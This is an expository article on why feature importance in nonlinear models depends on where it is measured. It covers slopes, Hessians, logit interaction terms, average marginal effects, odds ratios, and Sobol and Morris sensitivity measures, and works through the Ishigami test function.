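# Local and global feature importance in nonlinear models: why a feature's effect depends on where it is measured

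## What a linear coefficient says, and what changes when the surface curves

Feature importance measures how much an input variable matters to a model. The model may be a regression with three terms or a neural network with billions of parameters, but it takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns an output such as a price or a probability. People want importance scores to check a model before relying on it, to explain a decision to the person it affects, to decide which quantity to measure more carefully, or to learn about the process behind the data.

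The response surface of a model with two features is like a landscape, with the features as map coordinates and the output as the height of the ground. The surface can't be drawn for twenty features, but the same mathematics applies. A local measure of importance describes the surface at one input, a global measure describes it over all inputs, and a regional measure describes it over some of them, such as patients over 60. *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance* (Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford, 2023) is motivated by genetics. Researchers want to know how a gene relates to the progression of a disease across a population, but precision medicine depends on what the gene does in particular patients, which can differ from the population-wide relationship.

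A feature's effect also differs from its importance. The effect is the direction and size of the change in output when the feature changes, so it can be negative. Importance is a single non-negative score for how much the feature matters, by some stated measure. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "importance" only for scores based on how well a model predicts, while engineers apply the word to scores that involve no prediction error.

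### A plane has one slope per feature

Take the function

g = 2·x1 + x2

The response surface of g is a tilted plane. The slope of g in x1, or its partial derivative, is the rate at which g changes when x1 changes slightly and x2 stays fixed. This slope is 2, and the slope in x2 is 1. The gradient lists the slopes for all features at one point, and for g it is (2, 1) at every point.

On a plane the size of the step makes no difference either. Raise x1 by any amount h and the output changes by

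g(x1 + h, x2) − g(x1, x2) = 2h

which is 2 per unit, whether h is a thousandth or a thousand, and wherever the step begins. Averaging over a population changes nothing, because every member has the same slope. An analyst who reports the slope at one point, the effect of a large change and the average effect has reported one number three times. For this reason Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call linear coefficients "the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect".

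Even when the surface is a plane, a coefficient twice as large does not imply that x1 is twice as important as x2.

A linear coefficient depends on the units of its feature. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1549 in miles. The relationship is the same in all three, so the size of the coefficient alone cannot show how much height matters, and one cannot rank a slope per inch against a slope per year of schooling.

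The usual remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies. Gelman prefers two standard deviations, so that the result compares a low value with a high one. In a regression of Americans' party identification on their characteristics, using 1992 survey data, the raw coefficient is −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for the parents' party. But the parents' party is measured on a scale of several points, and after rescaling its coefficient is 1.66, the larger of the two. Rescaling does not change the model's fit.

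Rescaling makes slopes comparable, but it also ties them to a population. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, give the formula for a linear function. If the features vary independently, the variance of the output is the sum of each squared slope times the variance of its feature. For g,

V(g) = 4·V(x1) + V(x2)

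Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1 in the population as a whole. Then V(g) is 5, and x1 accounts for 4 of it, or 80%. Now look at a subgroup in which x1 barely varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while x2 varies as before. V(g) is 1.04, and x1 accounts for 0.04 of it, less than 4%. The slope in x1 is still 2. Anyone in the subgroup who did raise x1 by one unit would see the output rise by 2, but differences in x1 explain almost none of the differences between its members. (The software library OpenTURNS's *Taylor importance factors* extend the same calculation to curved functions by using the slope at the average input, an approximation that is exact only for a plane.)

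The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point against careless uses of heritability, the share of a trait's variation that is associated with genetic differences. As *Diversity and its causes* recounts, he argued that this share depends on which genotypes and environments the sampled population contains, so a different mix changes it without any change in the biology. Rescaled coefficients have the same problem when researchers compare them between datasets. Gelman credits Gary King with observing that a wider range for a predictor changes its rescaled coefficient even if the regression stays the same.

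Even on a plane, one kind of local score, the attribution, varies from input to input. An attribution assigns part of one particular output to one feature, usually by comparing the input with a reference input called a baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x1 contributes 2·x1 to g, which is 6 when x1 is 3 and 0.02 when x1 is 0.01. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise observes that a feature with a large coefficient can be very important globally but receive almost no credit for a particular prediction when its value is near zero. The analyst chooses the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions of this sort.

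### Curvature and interaction

Now replace the plane with a curved surface:

f = x1² + x1·x2

The slope in x1 is 2·x1 + x2, and the slope in x2 is x1. Both now depend on the input.

| Point (x1, x2) | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 | Steeper feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | x1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | x1 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 1 | x2 |

At (2, 1), the output is two and a half times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. At (1, −2), a slight change in x1 has practically no effect, and only x2 has a nonzero slope. The formula and units are the same in every row, so the two features change order only because the location changes.

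The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, shows why. Each entry is the rate at which one slope changes as one feature changes. For f, the rows are (2, 1) for the slope in x1 and (1, 0) for the slope in x2. Each extra unit of x1 therefore adds 2 to the slope in x1 and 1 to the slope in x2. Each extra unit of x2 adds 1 to the slope in x1 and leaves the slope in x2 unchanged.

These entries separate two causes of variation in the slopes. The 2 comes from the x1² term and measures curvature in x1 itself, which does not depend on x2. The two 1s come from the product x1·x2 and measure interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature changes with the value of the other. Moving from (0, 1) to (2, 1) raises x1 by two units and leaves x2 unchanged, so curvature adds 4 to the slope in x1, bringing it to 5. Moving from there to (1, −2) lowers x1 by one, which subtracts 2 through curvature, and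 lowers x2 by three, which subtracts 3 through interaction, so the slope falls to 0. With x1 fixed, f is a straight line in x2, so the slope in x2 changes only through interaction.

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) formally defines two features as interacting if the change in output from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. For numerical features, the mixed second derivative, squared and averaged over the inputs, must be greater than zero. For f the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the average of its square is 1. If two features do not interact, the function is a sum of two parts, one that does not depend on the first feature and one that does not depend on the second.

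Features with only two values can also interact. Ewald and colleagues use the example of two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an outcome that is 1 only when they differ. Switching the first feature from 0 to 1 raises the outcome if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1, so its average effect is zero. Knowing only one feature doesn't help predict the outcome, even though the two together determine it.

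A model with no interactions is called additive because it is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Its slopes can still vary. The function x1² + x2 has gradient (2·x1, 1), so x1 has the steeper slope when it is 3 and the flatter one when it is 0.1. Curvature alone can therefore reverse the ranking of the features. Additivity does guarantee that changing x1 from one given value to another has the same effect whatever x2 is. In this function, going from 1 to 2 always adds 3. The function x1·x2 lacks this property. It is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed, but each feature's slope depends on the other's value.

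Slopes stay constant across a region only if the Hessian is zero throughout it. A zero Hessian at one point is not enough. For example, the function x³ has a second derivative of zero at x = 0, but its slope, 3x², is zero there and positive on either side.

A feature can matter even where its slope is zero. Two of the slopes at the three points above are zero, for different reasons. At (0, 1), the slope in x2 is zero because x1 is zero. While x1 stays there, x2 can move any distance without changing the output, but x2 matters again once x1 changes. At (1, −2), the slope in x1 is zero because the point lies at the bottom of a valley in the x1 direction. A tiny step in x1 barely changes the output, but a larger step either way raises it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three grades of irrelevance: the output does not depend on the feature anywhere, it does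 not depend on the feature in some neighbourhood of an input, or the slope is zero at that input. Each implies the next, but not the reverse. Both zero slopes here meet only the last condition.

Curvature also affects the coefficients of ordinary linear regression, because analysts often fit a plane to a curved relationship. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) studies this case and calls the average outcome at each combination of features in the population the "response surface". If that surface is curved, the slope of the best-fitting plane depends on where the data lie. For example, if the outcome is exactly x², data spread evenly from 0 to 1 give a fitted slope of 1, data from 2 to 3 give a slope of 5, and data from −1 to 1 give a slope of 0. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) shows that the fitted slope depends on the distribution of the features if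 and only if the response is nonlinear. A single published coefficient is therefore no evidence that the effect is the same everywhere, since it may summarize many different slopes, weighted by where the sample fell.

### Five quantities that go by the name of importance

On a curved surface, the analyst has to choose which measure of sensitivity to compute. Razavi and Gupta (2015), writing for environmental modellers in *What do we mean by sensitivity analysis?*, observe that sensitivity is clearly defined only near a particular point, where it is the partial derivative. It has no unique definition for the whole surface, and the methods in use can lead to conflicting conclusions.

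The table gives five common quantities for g and f when x1 and x2 vary independently and evenly between −2 and 2. The first two rows start from the point (1, −2). The second row shows the absolute change when x1 moves down to −1 or x2 moves up to 0.

| Quantity | g: x1 | g: x2 | f: x1 | f: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the point | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in output for a step of 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
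| Average slope | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of output variance from the feature alone | 80% | 20% | 44% | 0% |
| Rise in mean squared error without the feature | 5.33 | 1.33 | 3.20 | 1.78 |

For the plane, x1 is ahead in every row. For f, the answer depends on the row.

The **slope at a point** measures how fast the output responds to a slight change in one feature at a given input. This is useful to an operator whose system is running at a known setting and will drift only a little. Venton and Wright regard local and global analysis as useful for different purposes, and recommend local analysis for evaluating a model at a specific point. IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a textbook chapter for modellers of human and natural systems, is stricter and states that local analysis is not considered valid for nonlinear models. Venton and Wright's position is better, because the slope of zero at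 (1, −2) is correct at that point, and the mistake would be to apply it to the whole surface.

**Effect of a finite change.** This is the change in the output when a feature moves from its present value to some other value. From (1, −2), a step of size h in x1, in either direction, raises f by h², while an upward step of size h in x2 raises it by h. With steps of 0.1, x2 has ten times the effect of x1. With steps of 1 the effects are equal, and with steps of 2 the effect of x1 is twice as large. So the ranking of the features at a single input can reverse when the step size increases.

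Scholbeck and colleagues recommend finite changes over slopes for interpreting nonlinear models. In one of their examples, using the slope to estimate the effect of a one-unit change gives an error almost as large as the true change. Slopes are even less useful for decision trees, which sort inputs into boxes and give every input in a box the same output. The slope is zero almost everywhere, and only a step long enough to cross into another box can change the prediction. However, someone must choose the size of the step, and the right number depends on the feature's units. One kilogram is a sensible step for body weight, but if the data are in grams, the same step is 1000. A long step can also end at an input unlike anything in the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. The result is also a single difference between two predictions, so it doesn't show how the prediction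 changes between those two points.

The **average slope over a distribution** measures how the output responds on average when everyone's value of the feature rises slightly. For f, this average is zero for both features because positive slopes on one side of the range cancel negative slopes on the other. The zero is correct as an average, but it doesn't mean the features are irrelevant. Averaging the absolute slopes prevents the cancellation and gives about 2.17 for x1 and 1 for x2, but it discards the direction. Scholbeck and colleagues propose dividing the inputs into regions where the effects are similar and averaging within each. The average slope in x2 is 1 where x1 is positive and −1 where x1 is negative, and these two numbers describe the effect of x2 far better than a single average does.

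A feature's **share of output variance** is the fraction of the variation in output across this population that comes from variation in that feature alone. The shares for f add up to only 44%, because the other 56% comes from the interaction between x1 and x2.

**Loss of accuracy when the feature is removed** is how much worse the predictions would be without it. It is the only one of the five that uses the actual outcomes as well as the model's output. The table assumes that the outcomes equal the function exactly and that the analyst builds the best possible predictor from the other feature. For g, with independent features, the loss is the squared slope times the feature's variance, so it ranks the features as the variance shares do. For f, x2 alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but x1 alone still predicts the x1² term.

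A feature's measured importance depends heavily on how one removes the feature, for instance by shuffling its values or by refitting the model without it. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, stresses that they capture a model's predictive reliance under one particular scheme, not statistical dependence in general. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model of daily bicycle rentals, in which shuffling and refitting put the same four features, among them temperature and humidity, in the top six but in a different order. They also describe a feature that is a noisy copy of another. It is informative on its own but adds nothing once the original is available, so a model refitted without it loses no accuracy.

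All of these quantities can describe either the model or the world. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) calls these "model" and "natural" importance, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the difference as a choice between describing a model's behaviour and describing the correlations in the data. A model can depend heavily on a feature that has no influence on the real outcome, and not depend at all on one that does, so a high score is evidence about the world only if the model has captured the real relationship between the feature and the outcome.

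## Logit regression: one coefficient, many effects on the probability

Logit regression, or logistic regression, is a standard model for outcomes with two possible values, such as whether a person votes or whether a patient recovers. Its output is a probability, p. A plane fitted directly to such an outcome can give predictions below 0 or above 1, so the model fits the plane to the log odds. The odds are p/(1 − p), the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio. With two features the model is

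log(p/(1 − p)) = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2

The right-hand side contains no squares or products, so the log odds have the same slopes at every input. The slopes of the probability p vary with the input because p follows an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat where p is near 0 or 1.

### How far the probability moves

A slight increase in p raises the log odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times that amount. Conversely, a slight increase in the log odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. One unit of x1 adds β1 to the log odds, so

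slope of p in x1 = β1·p(1 − p)

The table applies this to a model with a coefficient of 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

| Starting p | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 | Actual change in p when x1 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.231 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0238 | 0.031 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 0.006 |

The slope in x1 is about 25 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. Someone at 0.99 can gain at most one percentage point, however far x1 rises. The last column is smaller than the slope in every row because the curve flattens as x1 rises.

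Both slopes contain the factor p(1 − p), which cancels in their ratio. The slope in x1 is therefore twice the slope in x2 for every person, and the same is true of the average slopes in any population. The ranking of the features by slope is the same everywhere, although the size of each slope varies with p.

Finite changes can reverse this ranking if the coefficients have opposite signs. Suppose x1 has a coefficient of 1, x2 has a coefficient of −0.9, and a person has p = 0.95. Raising x1 by one unit raises p by 3.1 points, while raising x2 by one unit lowers it by 6.5 points. The feature with the smaller coefficient in absolute value has about twice the effect, because p can fall further from 0.95 than it can rise.

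The flattening also makes the effect of one feature depend on the others. In *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, Mize (2019) simulates a model whose log odds are −1 + 0.2·c + 2·b, where c is continuous and b is 0 or 1. Raising c from 15 to 20 adds 1 to the log odds in both groups, but p rises from 0.88 to 0.95 where b is 0 and only from 0.982 to 0.993 where b is 1. Methodologists call this compression. It is an interaction by the definition in the previous section, even though the log-odds formula has no product term.

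### What the product coefficient measures

Researchers who suspect that two features interact usually add their product to the model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + β12·x1·x2

In a linear regression, β12 would be the whole interaction, the same at every input. Many researchers read it the same way in a logit. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) explains why this is a mistake if the question is about probabilities. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) lists it as the tenth most cited economics paper of the century.

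The argument takes one more derivative. With the product in the model, the slope of p in x1 is

(β1 + β12·x2)·p(1 − p)

When x2 changes, the bracket changes, and so does p(1 − p), because x2 moves p along the curve. The product rule gives a term for each:

cross derivative = β12·p(1 − p) + (β1 + β12·x2)(β2 + β12·x1)·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

Probit regression, a close relative that replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, has a cross derivative of the same form. Writing u for the right-hand side of the model and φ for the normal density, it is

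[β12 − (β1 + β12·x2)(β2 + β12·x1)·u]·φ(u)

Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, draw several consequences from these formulas. If β12 is zero, the first term disappears but the second does not. For a logit, the second term is then β1·β2·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it when β1 and β2 have the same sign. If β12 is not zero, the two terms can have opposite signs, so the interaction can have the opposite sign to β12 for some people and not for others. The usual significance test on β12 does not test the cross derivative, which needs its own standard error at each input.

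Simonsohn's example is the decision to buy a house, where x1 is how much the buyer likes it and x2 is how good an investment it is. Let β0 be 0, β1 and β2 be 1, and β12 be 0.25. The table shows what happens when x1 rises from 0 to 1 at five values of x2. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of buying increase. The last column gives the change in p for the same model without the product term x1x2.

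| x2 | Odds ratio for x1 | Rise in p, β12 = 0.25 | Rise in p, β12 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.65 | 0.063 | 0.150 |
| −1 | 2.12 | 0.169 | 0.231 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 3.49 | 0.174 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

On the odds scale, liking the house matters more when the investment is better, consistent with the positive coefficient. On the probability scale, the effect grows until x2 reaches about 0 and then shrinks. It falls by 8 percentage points from x2 = 1 to x2 = 2, because a buyer facing such a good investment was already likely to buy. The cross derivative is also negative at (1, 1), where p is 0.905. Its two terms, 0.0216 and −0.1091, sum to −0.0875. The effect of x1 also rises and then falls in the last column, where the model has no product term.

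Ai and Norton found 72 economics articles, published between 1980 and 1999 in 13 journals, that used product terms in nonlinear models, and judged that none had interpreted the coefficient on the product term correctly. Mize, who quotes this result, examined the 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* from 2004 to 2016 that reported testing an interaction in a logit- or probit-based model. Fifty used only the product term's coefficient to decide whether the interaction was significant. Five provided the test needed for probabilities, either in the text or by implication in a graph. In 2018 the journal's editors declared the question settled and told authors to stop judging an interaction's significance from the coefficient.

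Mize acknowledges that this criticism assumes probability is the scale of interest. An author who meant to make a claim about log odds would have been right to use the coefficient. The counts also don't show how many of the published conclusions would change if someone redid the calculations.

The product term's coefficient can mislead in both directions about whether a feature's effect on p differs between groups. Mize simulates two datasets of 2,000 observations each. In the first, the coefficient is close to zero and not statistically significant, yet the effect of the continuous feature on p differs greatly between the two groups. In the second, the coefficient is significant, yet every effect Mize plots is 0.002 or 0.003 in both groups. When Mize evaluates the same two models over other values of the continuous feature, the pattern reverses.

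Researchers cannot test for an interaction by leaving the product term out of a logit and looking at the predicted probabilities. The shape of the logit curve always produces some interaction on the probability scale, so finding one there is not evidence that the variables interact in the world. Mize fits a logit without the product term to the employment of American parents in their late twenties. At 10 years of schooling, one more year raises the probability of having a job by 0.022 for mothers and 0.011 for fathers. With the product term included, the figures are 0.026 and 0.003. The first model understated the difference because it gave mothers and fathers the same coefficient for education. Models without the term can also find an interaction when the process that generated the data has none. In simulations by the political scientist Carlisle Rainey, which Mize cites, this happened every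 time under extreme conditions.

Mize advises including the product term, ignoring its coefficient and comparing predicted changes in probability directly. In one example, parents are less likely than childless people to have drunk alcohol in the last month, by 14.2 percentage points among men and 20.4 among women. Testing for interaction means testing whether those two gaps are equal.

### One number for a divided population

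Analysts often want a single effect for a whole population, and there are two common ways to calculate it. The average marginal effect is the mean of the effects calculated for each person at that person's own feature values. The effect at average values is the effect for a hypothetical person whose features all equal the population means. The two are equal when the model's prediction is a linear function of the features.

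On a logistic curve, the average effect and the effect at average values can differ greatly. Suppose half of a population has p = 0.02 and the other half has p = 0.98. Everyone's slope in x1 is 0.0196·β1, so the average slope is also 0.0196·β1. But the log odds of the two halves are equal and opposite, so their mean is 0, which corresponds to p = 0.5 and a slope of 0.25·β1. The effect at average values is therefore nearly 13 times the effect for any member of the population.

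Gelman and Pardoe (2007), in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, construct a similar case with a finite change. A binary feature has a constant effect on the log odds, and most people lie near one end of the curve or the other because of their values on a second, continuous feature. Switching the binary feature on typically moves p from 0.02 to 0.05, or from 0.96 to 0.99, and the average change is 0.03. At the mean of the second feature, p goes from 0.36 to 0.60, a change of 0.24. They also give a case where the change at the mean understates the average change, 0.03 compared with 0.11, because the mean lies near the flat end of the curve while many people lie on the steep part.

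Some researchers also object to calculating an effect for an artificial person who is 30 percent female, as Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012) note in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*. Mize prefers the average marginal effect as a default, partly because it uses combinations of features that really occur, but adds that in practice it rarely differs dramatically from the effect for the artificial person. Gelman and Pardoe likewise say that calculations around a central value can work well, but that problems arise when the population is very spread out or has many two-valued features.

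The average slope can also differ from the slope for every member of the population. If half of a population is at p = 0.5 and the other half at 0.99, the average slope is 0.13·β1, about half the true slope for the first group and 13 times the true slope for the second. Averaging separately within parts of the data, as in the bicycle rentals case below, avoids this. Whether the difference matters depends on what the average is used for. In *ginteff*, a guide to software for computing interaction effects, Radean (2023) argues that the average response is what matters for a campaign to raise voter turnout. When the cases are known individuals, as with the voting records of the nine US Supreme Court justices, individual effects may be more useful.

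Averages are least informative for interactions, because an interaction's sign can vary. In the house example, the effect of x1 grows by 11 points as x2 goes from −2 to −1 and shrinks by 8 as x2 goes from 1 to 2. The average of these changes is 1.5 points, which is far from both. Simonsohn uses this calculation to support an objection by the econometrician William Greene. Greene (2010) argues that tests of such effects are not necessarily informative and suggests ways of examining them without statistical tests. According to Simonsohn, Greene recommends plotting the effect at every value instead of averaging it.

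### Would log odds make the problem disappear?

One can object that all these difficulties come from looking at probabilities. On the log-odds scale, a logit model without a product term is linear in its features, and each coefficient is its feature's effect for everyone. If the model has a product term, its coefficient β12 is the interaction at every input. Odds ratios can be computed directly from the coefficients, without averaging or choosing a representative person.

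Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, uses 1988 data on 2,211 American women to defend odds ratios. Among white women, the odds of having a high-level job are 0.32 without a college degree and 0.79 with one. Among black women, they are 0.14 and 0.49. The degree adds more to the odds for white women (0.47 against 0.36) but multiplies the odds by more for black women (3.6 against 2.5). The difference between the two ratios is not statistically significant, so this is only an illustration. The ratio is a sensible measure for someone who wants to account for the groups' different starting points. Buis concludes that both comparisons are accurate but answer different questions.

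Later authors cited Buis for the stronger claim that odds ratios overcome most of the difficulties. Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, reply with an example in which a treatment raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 in one group and from 0.10 to 0.19 in another. The second group has the larger difference (9 points against 5) but the smaller ratio of probabilities (1.9 against 2), and the odds ratio is 2.11 in both groups. Whether the interaction is positive, negative or zero therefore depends on which measure is used.

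Within a model, a feature's log-odds effect is the same for every person. But Dow and colleagues also point out that the size of an odds ratio changes when the analyst adds features to the model, even features unrelated to the one of interest. Suppose the log odds are x + z, where x is 0 or 1, and z is −2 for half the people and 2 for the other half, whatever their x. In a model with both features, the coefficient of x is 1 and its odds ratio is 2.72. In a model without z, the coefficient falls to 0.45 and the odds ratio to 1.57, because the share of people with the outcome is 0.5 where x is 0 and 0.611 where x is 1. The average change in probability is 0.111 in both models.

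Many social scientists, in Gelman and Pardoe's experience, find probabilities more familiar and intuitive than odds. Gelman and Pardoe would still let an analyst summarize effects on a transformed scale if it is easier to interpret. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues distinguish the scale of estimation, on which the software fits the model, from the scale of interest, on which the results matter. Log odds are convenient for estimation, but a hospital planning its beds needs to know how many patients to expect.

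Simonsohn argues that the choice between the coefficient and the effect on the probability depends on the research question. Simonsohn calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from the bend in the curve, and "conceptual" if the features really influence each other's effects. For example, a school might text parents when a student misses homework, and a researcher might want to know whether this helps students with high grades less. If the question is how much the texts raise the chance of an A, the effect on the probability is the right measure, because students who were going to get an A anyway really cannot gain. If the researcher cares about how involved students are in the class and uses the grade only as a proxy, this ceiling is a defect of the proxy, and Simonsohn would use the coefficient.

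That advice is sound for the first question, but for the second it needs an assumption. The coefficient isolates the conceptual interaction only if the logistic curve describes how involvement turns into grades. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) shows how much can depend on the curve. Suppose the success rate is 0.6 with neither of two treatments, 0.8 with the first alone and 0.3 with the second alone. If the treatments do not interact, the rate with both is 0.5 in a linear model, 0.533 in a logit, 0.525 in a probit and 0.4 in a model where effects multiply the probability. The logit and probit nearly agree, so choosing between them would rarely matter here. The linear and multiplicative models differ enough that a rate showing no interaction in one would show an interaction in the other, and the success rates for the four treatment combinations alone cannot settle which scale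 is right.

Location dependence is therefore only partly a matter of output scale. Moving from log odds to probability, or to any other scale that rises smoothly with log odds, multiplies all the slopes at a given input by the same positive factor. This factor varies between inputs, so the change of scale can make a constant effect uneven or reverse the sign of an interaction, but it cannot change which of two features has the steeper slope at a given input. In a logit model without a product term, the features have the same ranking everywhere, and taking log odds removes the location dependence entirely. With the product term in the house example, the log-odds slopes are 1 + 0.25·x2 for x1 and 1 + 0.25·x1 for x2, so the slope is steeper in x1 at (0, 2) and in x2 at (2, 0). The ranking also varies between points for the function x1² + x1·x2 from the previous section, and no rescaling of the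 output can remove that variation.

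## The Ishigami test function: no slope at the centre, a large share of the variance

The ranking of the features also changes from place to place in the standard example of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs produce variation in its output. T. Ishigami and T. Homma published this function in 1990:

f = sin x1 + 7·sin² x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1

Each feature varies independently and uniformly between −π and π. Developers use this artificial function to test software because they can calculate its importance measures exactly. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Computer Models with joint metamodels* (2008), it appears in most comparisons of global methods, and *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) still uses it as a test case.

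### The slopes at the centre

The table gives the formula for each slope and its value at three inputs.

| Feature | Slope | At (0, 0, 0) | At (0, π/4, 0) | At (π/2, 0, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1 + 0.1·x3⁴)·cos x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 7·sin(2·x2) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.4·x3³·sin x1 | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |

The gradient at the origin, the centre of the range, is (1, 0, 0). An analyst who looked only there would keep x1 and discard the other two features. A different feature has the steepest slope at each of the other two input points.

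The partial derivatives with respect to x2 and x3 are both zero at the origin, but for different reasons. In the x2 direction, the origin is a minimum. Moving x2 to π/2 raises the output by 7, while changing x1 alone moves it by at most 1. In the x3 direction, the surface is flat because x3 only multiplies sin x1, which is zero there. Once x1 moves away from zero, x3 affects the output by scaling sin x1, by a factor of 1 when x3 is 0 and about 10.7 when x3 is π or −π. The Hessian at the origin shows the curvature in x2, where the second derivative is 14. But every second derivative involving x3 is zero there, so neither the gradient nor the Hessian shows that x3 matters.

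### Dividing the variance among the features

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, measures importance over the whole range. It splits a function into a constant, a piece for each feature and a piece for each combination of features. Every piece must average to zero over each of its own features. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, note that this condition makes the split unique.

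The constant is the overall mean. Here sin x1 averages 0 and sin² x2 averages 1/2, so the mean is 3.5.

The piece for a single feature is its main-effect function. To find it, hold that feature fixed, average the output over all the others, and subtract the overall mean. When x1 is fixed, 0.1·x3⁴ averages π⁴/50, or about 1.948, so the wave in x1 has an average height of 2.948. When x3 is fixed, sin x1 still averages zero, so the average output is 3.5 whatever x3 is. The three main-effect functions are therefore

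f1 = 2.948·sin x1

f2 = 7·sin² x2 − 3.5

f3 = 0

The piece for a pair of features is their interaction term. Hold both features fixed, average over the rest, and subtract the mean and the two main effects. Only x1 and x3 leave anything over:

f13 = (0.1·x3⁴ − 1.948)·sin x1

Adding the mean, the main effects and this interaction term gives back the original function. Because the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output.

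| Piece | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 4.346 | 31.4% |
| x2 alone | 6.125 | 44.2% |
| x3 alone | 0 | 0% |
| x1 and x3 together | 3.374 | 24.4% |
| Whole function | 13.845 | 100% |

A feature's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance it contributes alone. Its total Sobol index adds the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. The total indices are 0.56 for x1, 0.44 for x2 and 0.24 for x3. They sum to more than 1 because the totals for x1 and x3 both include the interaction between them.

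The feature x2 has the largest first-order index, although its slope at the centre is zero, while x1 has the largest total index. The two kinds of index suit different decisions. The first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned the feature's exact value. A researcher with the money to measure only one feature more precisely should therefore choose x2. The total index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every other feature. When it is close to zero, a modeller can fix the feature at any convenient value with little effect on the output.

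By that test, x3 has to stay in the model even though its first-order index is zero. Fixing x3 at 0 reduces the variance of the output to 6.6, less than half its usual value, while fixing it at π raises the variance to 63.8. These decreases and increases balance exactly over the range of x3, so learning its value does not reduce the variance on average. But x3 also determines how extreme the output can be. The output stays between −1 and 8 when x3 is 0, and ranges from −10.7 to 17.7 when x3 is π.

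Most real models have no formula to average by hand, so analysts estimate the indices from many runs. For the total index of x3, they run the model at a random input, replace only x3 with a new random value, and run it again. Half the average squared change in output estimates the variance that involves x3. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) reports that 25,000 runs of the Ishigami function gave first-order indices that summed to 0.768, close to the exact 0.756. That many runs may be impractical for a slow simulation.

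### Local changes at many scattered points

The Morris method, which Max Morris published in 1991, needs far fewer runs. The analyst divides each feature's range into a few levels and picks a random starting point on the resulting grid. The analyst then moves one feature by a fixed step, records the change in output divided by the step, and does the same for each other feature in turn. Morris called each ratio an elementary effect. With d features and R starting points, the method takes R·(d + 1) runs, or 40 for three features and ten starting points.

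Morris summarized each feature's elementary effects by their mean and standard deviation. As with any average slope, positive and negative values can cancel in the mean, and on the Ishigami function they cancel exactly for x2. Later users therefore added the mean of the absolute values. The table gives the exact values for the Ishigami function when the steps are so small that each elementary effect is a slope.

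| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the origin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean slope | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute slope | 1.88 | 4.46 | 1.97 |
| Standard deviation of the slope | 2.78 | 4.95 | 3.31 |
| First-order index | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

A feature whose mean absolute slope is near zero hardly matters anywhere. A large standard deviation of the slope shows that a feature's effect depends on where it is measured, but not whether this is due to interactions or to the feature's own curvature. The standard deviation is largest for x2, which interacts with no other feature, so its slope varies only because of its own curvature.

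The results also depend on the step size. Suppose an analyst uses five levels, at −π, −π/2, 0, π/2 and π, and a step of two levels. Every move in x2 then has length π. Since sin² x2 repeats every π, all the elementary effects of x2 are zero, and the feature with the largest first-order share appears irrelevant. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues warn in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that modellers generally overlook step size, although its influence can be profound.

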